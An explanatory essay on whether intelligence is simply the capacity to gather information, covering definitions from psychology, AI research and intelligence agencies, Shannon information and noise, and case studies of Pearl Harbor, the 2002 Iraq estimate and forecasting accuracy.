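# Intelligence as the capacity to gather information, and whether error, genetic flaws or randomness limit it

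## How has intelligence been defined, and what are information and noise?

Psychologists and researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) use the word "intelligence" for whatever lets a person, an animal or a machine learn, reason, solve problems and cope with unfamiliar situations. Governments use the word for information about rivals and threats and for the work of getting it. According to *Digitalizing Uncertain Information* (2025), the analyst Sherman Kent titled the first chapter of his book on the subject "Intelligence is Knowledge".

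Together, the two uses suggest that intelligence may simply be the ability to gather information well. If so, anything that degrades information should also limit intelligence. There are three obvious possible limits. Thinking systems make errors. Humans carry harmful gene variants, some of which may impair the brain. And part of what happens in the world is random, so no amount of thinking would predict it. Whether any of these would stop a machine from becoming much more capable than people depends on how one defines intelligence and measures information.

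Experts have never agreed on a definition of intelligence. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) contains 71: 18 from dictionaries, encyclopaedias and expert bodies, 35 from psychologists and 18 from AI researchers. Most fit roughly into three groups, which treat intelligence as an ability, a process, or success in reaching goals.

### Ability, process and success

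Definitions of intelligence as an ability are the oldest in modern psychology. In 1905, Alfred Binet built the first modern intelligence test, a set of 30 short tasks (naming parts of the body, comparing weights, counting coins) meant at first for children with learning problems. He thought that one "fundamental faculty" lay beneath such tasks, namely judgement, "otherwise called good sense". David Wechsler, whose tests later became the standard ones, described intelligence in 1958 as an "aggregate or global capacity" to act purposefully, think rationally and deal effectively with one's surroundings (quoted in *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment*, 2026). A 1997 statement signed by 52 experts describes it as "a very general mental capability" that involves, among other things, reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience.

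This way of talking reflects the fact that people who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others. The psychologist Charles Spearman called the factor that the scores share g, and IQ scores estimate it. Test makers set the average IQ at 100 and, in the United States, the standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) at 15 points, so a person with an IQ of 115 is one standard deviation above the average. An IQ is therefore a position within a group of people. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, point out that such a scale would not suit machines well, because one machine may outperform another by many orders of magnitude and the field keeps changing.

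Process definitions describe intelligence by what happens inside the mind or system. The psychologist Lloyd Humphreys called it the result of "acquiring, storing in memory, retrieving, combining, comparing" information and conceptual skills, and using them in new situations. The AI researcher Hideyuki Nakashima defines it as "the ability to process information properly in a complex environment", where what counts as proper isn't specified in advance and the system has to learn it as it goes. Jean Piaget, who studied the development of children's thinking, described two processes that correct each other. In assimilation, the mind fits new experience into its existing framework; in accommodation, it changes the framework to fit the experience. A child who classes the first pony she sees as a dog is assimilating, and she accommodates when she forms a new category for ponies.

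The success definitions come mostly from AI. Legg and Hutter found three common features in ten definitions by psychologists: an individual interacting with an environment, a goal for judging its success, and surroundings it does not fully know in advance. They combined these into "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", which they also turned into a formula for machines. They regard reasoning, planning and the other familiar abilities as causes of intelligence, which could also have other causes, including some that humans lack. John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, defined intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes advantages such as physical strength and rich parents.

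Nearly everybody who defines intelligence uses the word "ability" somewhere, so the definitions differ more clearly in how we would use them to judge which of two systems is more intelligent. Under an ability definition we would compare the abilities each system has, under a process definition how each handles information, and under a success definition how often each achieves its aims. Rosenbloom (2023), in *Defining and Explorting the Intelligence Space*, thinks that many of the rival definitions are about different things. He distinguishes choosing the best immediate action, improving by learning over a lifetime, and having the full range of human abilities, including language, self-awareness and cooperation.

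Two well-known definitions don't fit neatly into any of the groups. Edwin Boring wrote in 1923 that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure. Legg and Hutter find some sense in this, because if intelligence is not a particular skill and shows only through its influence on many skills, the abstract problems in a test may be as concrete a measure of it as anyone will get. François Chollet, the AI researcher behind the ARC series of puzzle tests, proposed in 2019 to measure how efficiently a system learns. *Intelligence Requires Grounding But Not Embodiment* gives his definition as "the efficiency with which a learner turns their experience and priors into new skills" (priors are what the learner had built in at the start). If two chess players began with the same priors and reached equal strength, one after a thousand games and the other after ten million, the first is far more intelligent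 on Chollet's measure.

### How often the definitions mention information

Legg and Hutter did not count how many of their entries mention gathering knowledge or information. The table gives the writer's own hand count. Its second column covers definitions that mention taking in or storing knowledge, facts, data or information. The third covers those that mention learning only in general terms.

| Origin of the definition | Name knowledge or information taken in | Mention learning only | Neither | Total |
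|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dictionaries, encyclopaedias, expert bodies | 6 | 8 | 4 | 18 |
| Psychologists | 3 | 5 | 27 | 35 |
| AI researchers | 1 | 1 | 16 | 18 |
| All | 10 | 14 | 47 | 71 |

About a third of the definitions mention gaining knowledge or learning, and most of these come from dictionaries and similar works. The AI researchers hardly mention either, even though their machines rely on taking in data. Another reader would classify a few definitions differently (WordNet's "profit from experience" counts here as neither), but the general pattern would be the same.

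Almost none of the definitions stop at acquiring knowledge. *The American Heritage Dictionary* defines intelligence as "the capacity to acquire and apply knowledge", and most of the others also require applying it in some way. Only V. A. C. Henmon's 1921 definition plainly stops at knowledge: "The capacity for knowledge, and knowledge possessed." The AI researcher Peter Voss comes close, defining intelligence as the skills needed to acquire knowledge in any field, but he also requires a general machine to improve its own abilities. Legg and Hutter challenge Henmon's definition by asking whether a library, which contains a great deal of knowledge, is intelligent. They conclude that knowledge is not enough by itself and that an intelligent agent must be able to use it for something.

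A count like this is only evidence of how people use the word. Dictionaries also borrow from one another, and the two collectors were recommending their own goal-based definition. Still, defining intelligence purely as the gathering of information would depart from how experts use the word.

### Definitions since 2025

Most of the recent definitions concern artificial general intelligence (AGI), a loose term for AI that is as broadly competent as a person. In *A Definition of AGI*, Hendrycks, Song and colleagues (2025) define it as AI that can "match or exceed the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated ...". They take ten broad abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the main modern map of human mental abilities, weight each at 10% and test machines with tasks adapted from human test batteries. OpenAI's GPT-4 (2023) scored 27% and its GPT-5 (2025) scored 57%, though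 both models now have successors. GPT-5 got full marks in mathematics and none for storing new long-term memories. Hendrycks and colleagues leave out touch and movement because they want to measure the mind rather than its sensors. A machine with poor sensors, which would gather less information about its surroundings, therefore need not score lower.

Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind similarly split general intelligence into ten cognitive faculties, with human abilities as the reference. Shane Legg, of the goal-based definition, is a co-author. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), which describes the latest in Chollet's puzzle series, keeps the focus on learning and defines AGI as the "ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can". Its puzzles are small interactive worlds without instructions or a stated goal. They test four abilities: exploration, modelling,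 goal-setting, and planning with execution. Exploration, which means gathering information, is included because in real environments "information is rarely provided passively".

Some definitions of intelligence include information, but each adds a condition about its use. *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence* (2026) measures how much goal-directed physical work a system gets out of each unit of information it irreversibly processes, and holds that receiving information or passing it on does not qualify. Djordjevic (2026), in *Intelligence as Useful Structure*, describes intelligence as the capacity to "acquire, compress, and deploy useful internal structure". Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, divides the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce by the length of its full description. A printed multiplication table for single digits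 has 100 entries of about 7 bits each, or about 700 bits in total, and scores about 0.01. A larger table scores lower. A short program that multiplies numbers of any size can produce ever more outputs without getting longer, so its score grows without limit. Choi uses this difference to distinguish memorising from knowing. The distinction is a good one, but the measure applies within one domain at a time, so a small program can "know" multiplication completely and be unable to do anything else.

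None of these proposals has become standard. In September 2026, after OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra, the head of the chip maker NVIDIA announced that AGI had arrived, and OpenAI's president made a similar claim. AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) noted that neither of them named a definition or a test, and no test is generally accepted. Musser, in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, attributes part of the confusion to people failing to separate breadth of ability from level of ability. For example, a pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate.

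### Capacity and performance

How much an error counts against intelligence depends on how intelligence is defined. Suppose someone who can multiply writes 7 × 8 = 54 late at night. Her answer is wrong, but most people would say she is no less able to multiply. They would be relying on the difference between a capacity (what a system can do) and a performance (what it did on some occasion).

Psychologists have long tried to separate intelligence as a capacity from what people know and how they perform. Hans Eysenck used three labels: intelligence A for the biological basis in the brain, B for what shows in everyday life, and C for the score on a test. Cyril Burt wanted measurement to exclude a child's zeal, interest and industry, which affect the score but which he did not count as intelligence. Raymond Cattell distinguished fluid intelligence, a general ability to deal with new problems,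 from crystallised intelligence, which is acquired knowledge and skill. Legg and Hutter describe a person with a great capacity to learn and very little schooling. An ordinary test, which samples what people know and can solve on the day, would underestimate that person. A "dynamic" test, in which the tester teaches and watches how fast the pupil improves, would be more accurate, but it costs more and is more open to the tester's bias.

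Machines raise the same difficulty. AGI Society reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness (the software that connects a model to the test) and 99.9% with one that preserved the model's reasoning between requests. The higher score may show what the model could do all along, or the model plus a memory may count as a different and better system. The definitions seldom help to decide between these interpretations. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) finds that the definition based on a well-educated adult leaves open whether it is enough for a system to perform when prompted. More broadly, *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) argues that observers only ever see intelligent behaviour, and that theorists rarely explain how intelligence produces it.

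On an ability definition, an error can spoil the result without reducing intelligence. On a process definition, if a system regularly loses information between storing and retrieving it, that loss is a fault in the intelligence itself. On a success definition, a single error is little evidence of how often an agent reaches its goals, but an agent whose errors ruin one attempt in ten reaches fewer of them over the long run, and so is less intelligent by definition.

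If intelligence is a capacity and every failure counts as a slip, no failure could ever show that the capacity is missing. One way to test for it is to change the conditions, by giving the system a second attempt, more time or a chance to check its work. If the failures then disappear, the capacity was probably there. But with unlimited time, a system can solve many problems by blindly trying every possible answer, and Legg and Hutter refuse to call that intelligence. The capacity therefore has to be defined with some limit on time or effort.

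### Bits, entropy and mutual information

Claude Shannon, an American engineer and mathematician, founded the mathematical theory of information in 1948. *A Semantic Generalization of Shannon's Information Theory and Applications* (2025) summarizes his definition as "information is uncertainty reduced". A message that leaves its reader as uncertain about a matter as before gives no information about it, however long the message is.

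Information is measured in bits. One bit is the information gained from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. If a prize is equally likely to be in any of eight boxes, asking "Is it in the first four?" leaves four boxes, a second question that halves the remaining boxes leaves two, and a third leaves one. Finding the prize therefore takes 3 bits, because 2 × 2 × 2 = 8. For *N* equally likely possibilities, the number of bits is log₂ *N*, which grows slowly, so twenty questions are enough for a million boxes.

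The uncertainty before anybody asks is the entropy, also in bits. When the possibilities are not equally likely, the formula weights each by its probability:

H = −(p₁ log₂ p₁ + p₂ log₂ p₂ + …)

With eight equally likely boxes, this comes to 3 bits again. If the prize is instead in the red box half the time, and the other seven boxes are equally likely the rest of the time, the entropy falls to about 2.40 bits, because a player who knows these odds has less left to find out.

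Real sources of information make mistakes, and for them one needs mutual information: how many bits one quantity, such as a report, carries about another, such as the state of the world. It equals the entropy before the report minus the average entropy that remains after it. Imagine an informant who answers yes-or-no questions and is right 90% of the time, whichever answer is true. The question has even odds, so the uncertainty at the start is 1 bit. After her answer the listener is 90% sure, and the uncertainty that remains is

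−(0.9 log₂ 0.9 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.137 + 0.332 = 0.469 bits.

She has supplied 1 − 0.469, or about 0.53 bits. Most people would expect closer to 0.9. The loss is so large because the listener does not know which of her answers are wrong, and so has to doubt all of them a little.

| How often the informant is right | Bits per answer, on an even-odds question |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0 |
| 60% | 0.03 |
| 70% | 0.12 |
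| 80% | 0.28 |
| 90% | 0.53 |
| 99% | 0.92 |
| 100% | 1 |

If she answers the three questions about the eight boxes and her mistakes are independent, her answers carry 1.59 of the 3 bits needed. A player who follows them opens the right box 73% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9), compared with 12.5% for a blind guess.

The figure of 0.53 bits applies only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. If the true answer is "yes" in one case out of a hundred and she is as reliable as before, her "yes" raises the probability from 1% to only about 8%, because her false alarms in the other ninety-nine cases far outnumber her correct "yes" answers. Her answer then provides 0.025 bits on average.

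Mutual information also helps explain exactly what is wrong with hoarding data. Djordjevic describes a toy world where an agent sees two random bits. One determines which action lets the agent survive, and the other is irrelevant. An agent that learns the rule stores 1 bit, which is relevant to survival. An agent that memorises every combination stores 2 bits, only 1 of which is useful. A third agent stores only the irrelevant bit, which is no use to it. In training, the memoriser did as well as the rule learner. Across 1,000 simulated environments with varying amounts of irrelevant detail, the rule learner always coped, the memoriser coped in about 54% and the third agent never did. The example is too small to confirm a theory of intelligence, but it shows that the entropy of what a system has stored is a different quantity from the information it has about something that matters.

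### Noise and bias

Error consists of noise, which varies unpredictably from one occasion to the next, and bias, which goes in the same direction every time. Bathroom scales are noisy if they read a kilo high one morning and a kilo low the next, and biased if they always read two kilos high. Averaging ten weighings removes most of the noise but leaves the two-kilo bias unchanged.

If the informant's mistakes are independent lapses of attention, asking her the same question three times and taking the majority answer raises accuracy from 90% to about 97%. Repetition doesn't help if her mistakes come from a false belief, because she will give the same wrong answer each time.

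On the other hand, a listener who knows about a bias can often undo it. The owner of the heavy scales can subtract two kilos and lose no information, but anyone unaware of a bias is left with the full error. On even-odds yes-or-no questions, an informant who always says the opposite of the truth supplies a full bit per answer to anyone who has noticed. Another informant might be right 90% of the time and err only by saying "yes" when the truth is "no". Her "no" is then completely reliable, and her answers carry 0.61 bits on average, compared with 0.53 for an equally accurate informant who errs equally in both directions. With this kind of bias, the information drops to zero only if she says "yes" to everything.

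Intelligence tests have both problems. A person's score varies a little from one sitting to another, which is noise, and Legg and Hutter note that longer tests reduce it. They also warn of cultural differences, language problems and poor eyesight, any of which can lower a person's score at every sitting, however long the test is.

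## What do intelligence agencies mean by the word?

English speakers used "intelligence" for a power of the mind for most of a century before they used it for news. Some of the oldest quotations in the Middle English Dictionary's *intelliǧence* entry come from Chaucer's translation of the philosopher Boethius, from about 1380. There, intelligence ranks above the senses, imagination and reason because it grasps the pure form of a thing. The sense of news appears by about 1475, when a character in a biblical play says (in modern spelling) that the angel Gabriel "gave him intelligence" that his wife would conceive.

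The dictionary's other senses suggest how this happened. People also used the word for knowledge in general, for a branch of learning such as geometry, and for knowledge of a particular fact. Its meaning could easily have extended from something known to something told. The Century Dictionary, which Wordnik reproduces, gives an intermediate sense, mutual understanding or the exchange of information, as in having "intelligence with the enemy". The Oxford English Dictionary also includes the obtaining of information and the people who obtain it for a government. Yanacek (2024), in *Intelligence*, describes how the word became more general over six centuries while gaining specialised meanings in psychology, security and computer science.

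According to the *en intelligence* entry in ConceptNet, a database of word meanings, Danish and Arabic each use two unrelated words for the mental ability and the agency. In Danish, these are *intelligens* and *efterretningstjeneste*. The shared English word is therefore weak evidence that intelligence agencies and psychologists mean the same thing by it.

### Official definitions

Governments have mostly defined intelligence as information. *Wanted* (Warner, 2002), an essay in the CIA's journal, collects the best-known examples. The National Security Act of 1947, the basic charter of the American agencies, defines "foreign intelligence" as information about the capabilities, intentions or activities of foreign governments, organisations and persons. *Why Define Intelligence?* (Baron, 2024) notes that the Act does not define "intelligence" by itself. A CIA guide from 1999 calls intelligence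 "knowledge and foreknowledge of the world around us", which policymakers need before they decide and act.

Sherman Kent, a Yale historian who became a senior CIA analyst, thought that the word caused confusion because it referred to "both a process and an end-product", as he wrote in 1946. His 1949 book, *Strategic Intelligence*, defines intelligence as the knowledge that a country's senior civilians and soldiers need to protect the national welfare. But only the first of the book's three parts is about knowledge. The other two are called "Intelligence is Organization" and "Intelligence is Activity".

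Mark Lowenthal, a former official and the author of a widely used textbook, combined all of this in one definition. He defines intelligence as including the process by which officials request information important to national security and agencies collect it, analyse it and give it to policymakers. He also includes the products of that process, the protection of both against foreign spies (counterintelligence), and operations that lawful authorities request. Warner thinks Lowenthal has the right categories but makes them too broad, since the weather in Asia may also be important to national security.

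"Intelligence" still has no agreed definition. Baron quotes the historian David Kahn, who compared the word to "news", which is almost impossible to define although every journalist knows what it means.

### Warner's telephone book

Warner accepts that policymakers may call the information they receive whatever they like, but he argues that "information" is too vague a definition of intelligence for the people who produce it. A telephone book contains many names that hardly anyone ever looks up. If information were enough, newspapers and atlases would be intelligence documents, and geographers would be intelligence officers. He concludes that information becomes intelligence through what people do with it.

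A book with 100,000 seven-digit numbers may contain up to 2.3 million bits, but an official can't use it to learn whether a neighbouring army will attack next month, because the mutual information between the book and the attack is zero. The internal directory of that army's headquarters might be much shorter and much more useful, because a newly listed supply office could be a sign of preparations. Somebody would still have to notice the new office and work out what it means.

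Warner then argues that secrecy also separates an agency from a newspaper. He builds on a 1958 article by a CIA officer, writing as R. A. Random, who described intelligence as official and secret. For Warner, an activity is intelligence if it would fail once its foreign targets noticed another country's involvement and changed their behaviour. Reading a rival's coded telegrams is an example, because the rival will change the code if it finds out. He defines intelligence as "secret, state activity to understand or influence foreign entities". "Influence" covers covert action, meaning operations that affect events abroad without revealing which government is responsible.

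Within months, another CIA officer, Bimfort, had objected to Random's version in *A Definition of Intelligence*. Bimfort agreed that secrecy is critical but called it "not a universal attribute", since agencies also receive open reports from representatives abroad, work on open material and publish some of their findings. Warner's fuller list of conditions partly meets this objection, because it requires only that the work depend on confidential sources and methods "for full effectiveness". An agency may therefore also use open sources such as newspapers.

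Still, the telephone-book argument does not show that intelligence must be secret. A telephone book lacks relevance and analysis, and a secret one would lack them too. By Warner's definition, a secret state agency that tried to understand foreigners and got nearly everything wrong would still be doing intelligence, though a psychologist would be unlikely to call a person with the same record intelligent.

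### What the definitions mention and what agencies do

In 2023, two American scholars collected 36 English-language definitions of intelligence from 1945 onwards and counted how many used particular words. "Information" appears in 26 of the 36, "policy" in 15 and "foreign" in 14. Secrecy appears in only 8, despite its importance to Warner. They then compared the definitions with a dataset of 416 intelligence agencies in 113 UN member states and Taiwan.

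| Activity | Definitions that mention it (of 36) | Agencies that do it |
|---|---|---|
| Collection | 13 (36%) | 67% from human sources, 78% by technical means |
| Analysis | 6 (17%) | 89% |
| Counterintelligence | 3 (8%) | 73% |
| Covert action | 4 (11%) | 15% |

Nearly nine in ten agencies do analysis, but only one in six definitions mentions it. Counting words explains part of the gap, because an author who writes "knowledge" or "understanding" may well assume that someone has done some analysis. Even so, the frequent use of "information" in definitions is a poor reason to define intelligence as gathering information. Barely a third of the definitions mention collection, and more agencies do analysis than either kind of collection.

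The figures are also a problem for Warner's definition. Over a third of the agencies mainly watch their own country's citizens, which his definition would classify as law enforcement or governance. The two scholars therefore kept "secret state activity" but replaced "foreign entities" with "a threat" and added defence against that threat. Warner included "influence" to cover covert action, which about one agency in seven carries out. The true share may be higher, since governments don't usually disclose covert action.

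### Is an agency like a mind?

Kent thought that an agency does what everybody does, on a larger scale. In his preface, which appears in Spanish in *Inteligencia Estratégica* (2018), he describes intelligence work as the simple and natural attempt to get knowledge that can support a good course of action. The job is so big that a group has to do it, which brings division of labour, administration and personnel problems, but he regarded these as external to what intelligence work essentially is.

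One way to test Kent's view is to follow the steps of intelligence work, which practitioners call the intelligence cycle. Somebody sets the questions. The agency then collects information, processes it into a usable form, analyses it and reports to someone who acts. We can compare these steps with what a woman does when she is thinking of buying a used car.

She starts by asking whether the car is sound, so she knows where to look. Agencies depend on their questions just as much. *The Content of Intelligence*, a paper in the CIA's archive, describes an American transport officer who had to land troops and equipment at Algiers during the Second World War. He had very detailed information about the port, but nobody had told him that huge barrels of wine and bales of straw covered almost every square yard of the docks. He was also unsure how wide the streets to the airfield were, so he removed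 the wings from his fighter aircraft, although at least one route was wide enough for them. According to the paper, agencies fail to learn some things because "no one asked the right question".

The buyer collects information by looking under the bonnet, listening to the engine and reading the service history. An agency uses informants, intercepted messages and photographs. Both then have to process the material before they can use it. The buyer may need to convert miles to kilometres, and the agency may need to break a code or translate from Korean.

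Analysis combines facts to reach conclusions that no single fact would support. The car's recorded mileage is low but its pedals are badly worn, so the buyer suspects that somebody has turned back the counter. *The Content of Intelligence* similarly divides its subject into basic description, reports on current events, and speculation about what another country may do next. It holds that such speculation is meaningless without the basic description.

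The comparison fits less well at the last two steps, because the buyer reports to nobody and makes the decision herself, while an agency usually hands its conclusions to a client. Kent wanted it that way and, as War on the Rocks recounts, strictly separated the "thinkers" in intelligence from the "doers" in policy. He also saw the difficulty this creates. According to *The Kent Kendall Debate of 1949*, his remedy was to give analysts institutional independence to keep them objective, and to urge them to seek "guidance" from policymakers to keep them relevant.

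Agencies sometimes try to shape events as well as gather information, so De Graaff argues in *Two Souls in One Body* that definitions based only on information prepare students badly for the work. *Collective discussion* criticises the whole idea of intelligence as a cycle that serves policymakers, partly because intelligence professionals increasingly have to deal with law enforcement as well. The cycle is best treated as a list of necessary jobs that can be done in any order.

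With that caution, the comparison holds well for the middle steps. Collection without analysis is not intelligence in either sense. An agency that recorded every telephone call in a foreign capital but never listened to them would be no more intelligent than Legg and Hutter's library.

The two meanings differ in at least four ways. The most obvious is secrecy, which a mind doesn't need. A mathematician can prove a theorem in front of an audience, but an agency has to intercept messages secretly because people would soon stop sending them if they knew.

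Agencies also tend to have targets who resist. Abram Shulsky, whom Warner quotes, describes their search for truth as a struggle with "a human enemy who is fighting back". Most problems that people solve, including the puzzles in an IQ test, don't involve such an opponent. An opponent also makes it harder to judge a source by its record. An informant who makes random mistakes and has been right 90% of the time will probably be right about as often in the future, but a double agent may tell the truth about ninety-nine small matters in order to lie about the hundredth. This is a difference of degree, since car buyers also have to deal with people who lie, and American agencies have assessed risks that don't involve deception, such as those of climate change.

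Because an agency gathers information for a client, it is unclear whose intelligence we should judge. If a minister ignores a correct warning and the country suffers, the agency did its analysis well, but the government as a whole failed to reach its goal. If intelligence means success in reaching goals, we would have to judge the agency together with the people who set its questions and use its answers. The buyer both gathers the information and acts on it, so if she ignores the worn pedals, the failure is hers.

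The most important difference is that the official definitions mostly describe a product, whereas psychologists describe a trait. A government can copy intelligence, steal it or buy it from an ally, and the intelligence can go out of date. None of this is true of a person's ability to reason. An agency that lost all its sources would soon have no new intelligence. If we locked the car buyer in a dark room, she would also stop learning about the world, but she would be no less intelligent.

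An agency's counterpart to her ability is its skill at asking good questions and drawing correct conclusions from whatever reports it has. Kent's "process" comes closest to this skill, but a process can be done badly, and neither Kent nor Warner made doing it well part of the definition.

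## Why do agencies fail when they have the information?

On 7 December 1941, Japanese aircraft attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, Hawaii, and killed more than 2,400 people. American codebreakers had been reading Japan's diplomatic messages for over a year, so people often cite the attack as an example of a government's failure to use information it had, although historians disagree about how much it had.

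### Pearl Harbor

The best-known account is *Pearl Harbor: Warning and Decision* (1962) by Roberta Wohlstetter, a researcher at the RAND Corporation. According to The New York Review of Books, it was the first to apply information theory to the case. Wohlstetter found many signals of the attack. In January 1941, the American ambassador in Tokyo passed on a rumour that Japan was planning to attack Pearl Harbor. In September, Tokyo asked its consulate in Honolulu to divide the harbour into five areas and report which ships were in each. On the morning of the attack, a radar station detected a large group of aircraft nearly an hour before the first bombs fell. In his foreword to the book, the economist Thomas Schelling called the failure "a supremely ordinary blunder" by a well-informed government (excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise*, 2018).

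Each signal also had an innocent explanation. Tokyo was full of rumours, Japanese consulates in other ports were also reporting on ships, and the officer who took the radar report was expecting American bombers from California. Wohlstetter concluded that officials could not pick out the true signals from a mass of irrelevant ones before the attack, though it was easy afterwards. She called the irrelevant signals "noise", a broader meaning than unpredictable error.

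The strength of a signal as evidence depends on how much more likely it is before an attack than at other times. Suppose Tokyo would certainly ask for a plan of the harbour if it intended to attack, but had a 50% chance of asking even if it didn't. The request would then only double the odds of an attack, for example from 1:100 to 2:100.

The Americans' expectations also misled them. The CIA's *Pearl Harbor Estimating* puts most of the blame on a "faulty stereotype" of Japan. For example, planners generally believed that Japan was too weak to mount more than one big operation at a time, so accurate reports that Japanese troop ships were heading towards Malaya made Hawaii seem safer. While planners believed this, more accurate reports about the ships would only have made them more confident of the wrong conclusion.

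Other historians object that nobody had collected the decisive signals. David Kahn pointed out in 1991 that none of the messages the Americans had decoded mentioned an attack on Pearl Harbor, and he blamed the failure on collection rather than analysis. The Japanese navy did not tell Japan's diplomats about the plan, and its aircraft carriers kept radio silence on the way. The US Navy intercepted messages in the Japanese navy's main code but could read very little of it before the attack. When codebreakers worked through the backlog after the war, they found messages about the preparations.

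The Battle of Midway, six months later, supports Kahn. By then, Navy codebreakers in Hawaii could read enough of the Japanese naval code to know that Japan would attack a place it called AF. They suspected AF was Midway, so they had the base there announce by uncoded radio that it was running out of fresh water. Soon they read a Japanese report that AF was short of water. The American fleet lay in wait and sank four Japanese carriers. The comparison with Pearl Harbor isn't perfect, because by 1942 nobody needed persuading that Japan might attack.

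The National WWII Museum's *US Intelligence Failures at Pearl Harbor* blames both gaps in knowledge and misread signs, which seems right. The Americans had enough information to see that war was close, and on 27 November the Navy Department sent its Pacific commanders a "war warning". The warning listed the Philippines, the Malay Peninsula and Borneo as possible targets, but not Hawaii. With better judgement, the Americans might have had more patrol aircraft in the air around Hawaii. But to learn the place and date of the attack, they would probably have needed messages that they could not yet read.

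### The 2002 estimate on Iraq

In October 2002, American intelligence agencies issued a joint estimate that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear weapons programme. The United States invaded in March 2003, and inspectors then found no stockpiles and no active nuclear programme. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported in 2005 that the agencies had been "dead wrong" in almost all their pre-war judgements about these weapons.

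The commission criticised collection as well as analysis. Much of the case for mobile biological weapons laboratories came from one Iraqi defector, code-named Curveball, who had made up his story. The Americans had received about a hundred reports from him through German intelligence but had not questioned him themselves. Since the reports all came from him, their number did not make the story more reliable.

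Better collection would not have prevented some of the other mistakes. Iraq had been trying to buy high-strength aluminium tubes. CIA analysts concluded that the tubes were for centrifuges, which enrich uranium. Specialists at the Department of Energy thought they were more likely for Iraq's existing rocket programme, and they were right.

In one case, collecting more information may have made the error worse. Satellite images seemed to show growing activity at suspected chemical weapons sites. The commission found that the analysts had not realised satellites were photographing those sites more often, which may explain all of the apparent increase.

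The analysts also knew that Iraq had hidden weapons in the past. They treated signs of weapons as confirmation and the absence of signs as evidence that Iraq was hiding them well, so no inspection result could count against their belief that Iraq had weapons.

After these failures, the American agencies rewrote their standards for analysis. *Better Together* describes a test in which fifteen people used the new standards to rate 64 reports on made-up intelligence problems. Individual raters were unreliable despite their training, but averaged ratings were much better. The paper recommends at least three raters for each report.

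### Are such failures inevitable?

Long before the Iraq war, the political scientist Richard Betts argued in *Analysis, War, and Decision* (1978) that reorganising agencies could not prevent such failures, because evidence is usually ambiguous and reforms weaken with time. He adds that leaders often dismiss correct estimates, so he thinks most major failures have more to do with leaders' psychology than with analysts missing something.

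Betts also argues that the usual remedies are impractical or create new problems. If analysts always describe the worst case, leaders will either pay for needless mobilisations or stop listening. An agency can appoint a devil's advocate to argue against the prevailing view, but colleagues know he would object to anything, so they learn little from his objections.

The rarity of attacks makes the problem worse, because even an accurate warning system can give mostly false alarms. Suppose an attack comes in one week out of 1,000, or about once in nineteen years. A warning system catches 95% of attacks and gives a false alarm in 5% of quiet weeks. Over 100,000 weeks, it will warn of 95 of the 100 attacks and give 4,995 false alarms in the 99,900 quiet weeks. Only 95 of its 5,090 warnings, or about 1.9%, will be right.

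Such a warning is still useful, because it means an attack is almost nineteen times as likely as before. A week without a warning is also safer than average, with a risk of about 1 in 19,000. But a leader who mobilises the army at every warning will do so two or three times a year, nearly always for nothing. Israel made expensive preparations in the spring of 1973 for an attack that did not come, and was then taken by surprise when Egypt and Syria attacked in October.

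An agency can reduce false alarms by demanding stronger evidence before it warns, but it will then miss more attacks. The table shows this trade-off for the same system, assuming that the strength of the evidence follows one bell curve in quiet weeks and another, with a higher average, in weeks with an attack.

| False alarms per 1,000 weeks | Attacks missed | Chance that a warning is right |
|---|---|---|
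| 200 | 0.7% | 0.5% |
| 50 | 5% | 1.9% |
| 10 | 17% | 7.7% |
| 1 | 42% | 37% |
| 0.1 | 67% | 77% |

The right row for an agency depends on how much worse a missed attack is than a false alarm, and the table doesn't show that. *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* also considers timing, because an analyst who waits for more signals will be surer of her warning but will leave less time to act on it.

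*Judging political judgment* (Tetlock and Mellers, 2014) describes how agencies go from one failure to another. After a notorious mistake, politicians demand that it never happen again, and the agency simply becomes quicker or slower to raise the alarm. American agencies failed to prevent the attacks of 11 September 2001, and a year later they overestimated Iraq's weapons. These two cases fit the pattern but don't prove it.

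The two psychologists also suggest a reply to Betts. An agency that gets better at telling real threats from harmless events can reduce misses and false alarms together. For example, it could add a second system that is as good as the first and makes its mistakes independently. If it acted only when both gave a warning, it would catch 90% of attacks, and 27% of its warnings would be right. A single system with the same rate of false alarms would catch only 69%. The benefit disappears if both systems rely on the same defector.

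Betts accepted that agencies could make small improvements, so the disagreement is mostly about how large the improvements can be. Past reforms are poor evidence on this. Mandel and Tetlock (2018), in *Correcting Judgment Correctives in National Security Intelligence*, argue that agencies adopted their analytic methods on the advice of respected insiders, without testing them properly, and that some of the methods may make analysis worse. Betts is surely right that some failures are inevitable, but we can't infer from this how many are.

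### How accurate are intelligence forecasts?

Famous failures are a bad sample of intelligence forecasts, because correct forecasts don't prompt inquiries. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, instead examined almost all the forecasts made over about six years by 15 Canadian government analysts who covered the Middle East and Africa. In internal versions of their reports, the analysts gave their forecasts numerical probabilities, such as a 1 in 10 chance that either of two countries would decide to start a war within six months. Outside experts then determined whether the predicted events had happened.

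Of 1,514 forecasts, 94% gave the actual outcome a probability above 50%. Mandel and Barnes also used the Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if it didn't). Lower scores are better. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, and the Canadians scored 0.074. Their forecasts accounted for 76% of the variation in outcomes, compared with about 20% for the best political experts in an earlier study by Philip Tetlock.

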